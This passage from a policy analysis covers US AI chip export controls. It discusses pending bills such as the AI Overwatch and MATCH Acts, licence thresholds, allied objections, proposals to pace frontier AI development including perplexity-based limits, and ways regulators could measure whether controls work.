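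Officials did worst on the fifth guardrail, procedural safeguards such as public comment, court review, internal watchdogs and published reports. BIS took comments too late to prevent mistakes, and private consultation replaced public comment. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026, Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Teter relayed the Chinese companies' position to US agencies. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits.

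Asking buyers whether a condition is workable is sensible, but American cloud companies and outside security experts did not get an equal chance to comment. The usual reason for secrecy is fear of stockpiling, which did not apply here because the policy made buying easier.

### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon write chip controls into law. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published the final package nor voted on it, so the details here come from earlier versions.

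The White House had not endorsed the bills by mid-November, although it had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times. A veto looks unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending in it (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

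### Where to draw the line, and whether to move it

A narrow limit costs sellers and bystanders less, but companies can design around it. A broad one is harder to avoid and catches more harmless products. The AI Overwatch Act tries to combine the two by creating one tier of chips that need a licence and another that sellers can't send to Chinese companies at all. An amendment that Representative Brian Mast offered in June 2026 defines them like this:

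| Treatment | Data-centre chips in the tier |
|---|---|
| Licence needed | TPP of 4,800 or more; a lower TPP with high performance density; or memory speed of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, with similar limits on links |
| Banned | TPP of 21,000 or more; density of 21 or more with a TPP of at least 1,600; or any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the TPP or density tests in the row above |

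These limits take account of the earlier design-arounds. The H20 would need a licence because of its fast memory. The H200 would stay in the licence tier, but Nvidia could not design a new chip with a TPP of 20,900 and sell it to China, because the ban on newer chips starts at a much lower level. However, the banned tier has no memory limit, so a new chip much like the H20 would escape the ban and need only a licence.

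The amendment also leaves out chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres. That spares gamers, but it makes the treatment of a powerful card depend partly on how its maker advertises it. Sastry and colleagues warned that a developer might one day train models on many linked gaming cards.

A fixed limit lets companies plan and gives lobbyists fewer chances to influence it, but it becomes outdated as chips improve. Updating the limit avoids this but makes it depend on whoever chooses the new numbers. In the computer controls of the 1990s and 2000s, officials relied on industry sales forecasts that turned out to be wrong. A limit tied to the best chip sold in the previous year would not require a forecast.

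Mast's amendment would bar BIS from changing the amendment's numerical limits until 24 months after the Commerce Department gives Congress a strategy report, and it sets no deadline for that report. If the compute used for leading models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it will grow 16- to 25-fold in those two years. The freeze would stop an administration from quietly loosening the rules, but it would also stop BIS from using this law to close a new gap. Congress could instead let BIS tighten a limit immediately but require it to wait before loosening one.

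### A ban or a conditional licence

A ban is easy to administer, and companies know what is allowed. But barred customers stop sending officials information, and some of them turn to smugglers. A licence keeps some legal trade going and produces records, but its conditions have little effect unless someone can check them, and officials can use their discretion to favour a company or a trade negotiation.

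The AI Overwatch Act would add a check by Congress for chips in the licence tier. Under Mast's amendment, Commerce would have to send each proposed licence to two committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days for those submitted in high summer. It would have to name the buyer, state the number of chips, and certify, with supporting analysis, that the sale would not help the buyer's military or leave American customers short. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the US has reviewed arms sales in the same way since 1976.

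Congress would have limited power to stop a sale. Both houses would have to pass a joint resolution within the review period, and the president could veto it. Since the president's own officials would have proposed the licence, opponents would usually need two-thirds of each house to override him.

Under the bill, the committees would have seen each approval in advance, and that information may prove more useful than the power to block. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that records Mast released that month show Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped by then. Approvals alone therefore greatly overstate the computing power that Chinese companies had gained.

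The bill could repeat several past side effects. Mast's version would cancel existing licences for Chinese buyers on the day it becomes law, which could leave Nvidia with unsold stock, as the sudden H20 requirement did in 2025. The loss should be smaller this time because Nvidia has already stopped those shipments. Commerce would then have to refuse all new applications until two weeks after its strategy report, so it could shorten or prolong the ban by choosing when to finish the report.

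"Trusted" American companies could send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence, provided they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. Officials would only have to consider extending this exemption to companies from allied countries. European cloud companies could therefore face the same disadvantage they complained about under the AI Diffusion Rule.

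Accounts of the latest text also differ on how long the ban on the most advanced chips would last. Lau and colleagues call it permanent, while Eastland says it would last at least 18 months. A temporary ban would force a review, but it would give Chinese buyers a date to wait for.

### Should controls be open to negotiation?

The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the bills would put chip controls into law, so that a future president could no longer trade them away in negotiations. Bargaining has had some success, as in the 2025 truce over rare earths. A president who can't offer to relax chip controls will have less to bargain with the next time China restricts a mineral.

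However, trading away a control encourages Beijing to restrict something else, and it makes the security case less credible to allies whose companies have given up sales because of that case. The government could reduce both problems by deciding beforehand which controls it will never trade. The licence requirement for the most advanced chips would be an obvious candidate, while the reach of the Affiliates Rule could stay negotiable. Congress could then put a control's purpose and reporting duties into law and let BIS set the technical numbers.

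### Acting alone or with allies

A country that acts alone can move quickly and needs nobody's consent. Acting alone works for Nvidia's best chips, because no foreign supplier can replace them, but it works badly for chipmaking equipment, where ASML gained Chinese sales that American toolmakers had lost.

The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would press allies to adopt matching controls. As introduced, it gives them 150 days, with one possible 90-day extension. The Commerce Department would then apply American rules to the equipment of any ally that had not complied, even machines with only a trace of American content. The controls would cover every deep ultraviolet immersion machine, the older kind that Chinese chipmakers still rely on.

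The bill avoids some earlier mistakes. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China from its countrywide controls, which should spare Samsung and SK Hynix. Commerce could lift the American controls on an ally that adopts equivalent ones. Eastland reports that negotiators have also softened a planned ban on servicing restricted machines already in China to a requirement that companies get US permission.

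Allied governments still object strongly. During a visit to Beijing in November, the Dutch foreign minister said his government was focused on preventing the bill from passing (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis complained that Washington wanted to block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips to China (Freedom Bunker, *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant*, 2026). A ban on Blackwell sales would address part of that complaint. The Netherlands also has reason to fear retaliation like the mineral controls that followed its 2023 equipment limits.

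Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article, argues for leaving the matter to the president. It notes that in 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two ASML machines from Washington without a law like the MATCH Act. That is a fair example of what negotiation can achieve, but ASML had already sold a lot of equipment to Chinese companies by then. A deadline might bring agreement sooner, but it might also persuade European toolmakers to remove American parts from their machines, which would permanently weaken Washington's hold over them.

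### Notice before or after

The Match Act would also give Chinese chipmakers at least five months to stockpile. The bill addresses this risk by requiring officials who want the extension to tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling. BIS usually issues rules that take effect immediately, which avoids a rush to stockpile but means that any mistakes in the rules stay in force until they are corrected.

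A regulator could reduce both problems with a standstill. It would publish the draft rule and immediately cap each buyer's purchases at its average rate over the previous year while people commented. New buyers would have no purchase history, so they would need a small allowance. When a rule only loosens a control, buyers have no reason to rush to buy, so officials can ask for comments first.

### Slowing down frontier AI

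In autumn 2026 the leaders of some American AI companies proposed limits on their own work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would let the government block risky training, place evaluators inside the companies, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build the next one.

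This goes far beyond current federal policy. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly authorises no compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Compute would matter most for the power to block training, because it is one of the few useful figures available before a run starts. The waiting period would be harder to enforce, because the company would still have its chips, and a model researching its successor would look much like a model doing other work. Tools for checking this from outside the company are still at the research stage, so enforcement would depend on the evaluators inside it.

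Congress could also choose which companies to watch by how much they spend. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a draft of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI safety, would cover developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in three years. Spending includes experiments that a count of one model's training compute can miss, but a company with cheaper methods could stay below the threshold.

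Limits on training could have side effects similar to those of the chip controls. Developers would have reason to start large runs before a limit took effect, just as Chinese companies ordered chips before the controls did. If developers kept buying chips during a pause, they could train a far larger model as soon as it ended. Work could also move to countries without the limit. For that reason, Barnett and Scher call for an international "off switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), meaning the ability to monitor AI development everywhere and halt it if governments agree to. They see controlling specialised chips as a main way to enforce a long halt, but leave open which chips inspectors would need to monitor.

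**Perplexity as a yardstick.** Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that their suggested measure was perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text:

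*Perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)*

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it captures improvements in algorithms as well as increases in compute. A regulator could also measure it on unpublished text, without relying on the developer's records. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement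 learning.

The two companies are competitors, and each may prefer a measure that suits its own models. But Kaplan's last objection is still persuasive, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Nvidia's A800 got around the first chip limits similarly. Perplexity would be safer as one of several triggers, alongside tests of what a model can do and a count of all the compute behind it.

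### Building a control that officials can evaluate

BIS has issued most of its rules without saying what result would count as success. The remote access rule is new enough that the bureau could still define success for it, and the table outlines how.

| Element | What BIS could do |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Before 17 February 2027, count the chips abroad that serve Chinese companies |
| Stated aim | Say how far that number should fall, separately for training models and running them |
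| Published data | Each quarter, report applications, refusals, waiting times, and chips approved and delivered |
| Review date | Compare the results with the baseline after a year, and have GAO check the comparison |
| Exit condition | Name a result that would lead BIS to loosen the rule, such as smuggling that grows by as much as renting shrinks |

The limit of 12 million TPP can also be used to test whether operators adjust to the rule. If many data centres serve Chinese customers with 700 to 757 H100s and very few use slightly more, operators are adjusting, and the number of data centres just below the limit shows by how much. BIS would need figures from sites below the limit to run this test.

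Random inspections would help too. Inspectors now go mostly where they suspect trouble, which is a good way to catch smugglers but can't show how common smuggling is. Suppose BIS picked 300 sites at random and found all their chips in place. If 1 percent of all sites had lost chips, the chance of such a clean result would be:

*0.99^300 = 4.9 percent*

BIS could then be fairly confident that the true share was below 1 percent, as long as the inspectors had not been looking at dummy servers.

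Publishing licence data could let companies learn about their competitors' customers and let smugglers see which countries get the most scrutiny. Quarterly totals by country, released after a delay, would reveal little about any one company. Sastry and colleagues recommend pilot studies for untried tools, and cite a joint experiment in the 1980s that showed seismographs could detect nuclear tests.

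The pending bills do more of this than earlier rules did. The AI Overwatch Act would require Commerce to assess whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, which is the central dispute about the H200. But Commerce also grants the licences. GAO's reviews of the old computer limits found gaps that the president's reports had left out, so Congress should ask for an outside check here too.

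The Match Act has something close to an exit condition. Under the Senate text, it covers additional types of equipment only if China and other countries of concern can't make enough comparable machines to meet 75 percent of their own demand. Comparable means that chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use them. But the text applies this test as of the day the bill becomes law. If Chinese toolmakers caught up in 2029, the controls would still cover the equipment, and ASML would lose sales with no gain in security. Congress could fix this by having officials repeat the test in the annual review that the bill already requires.
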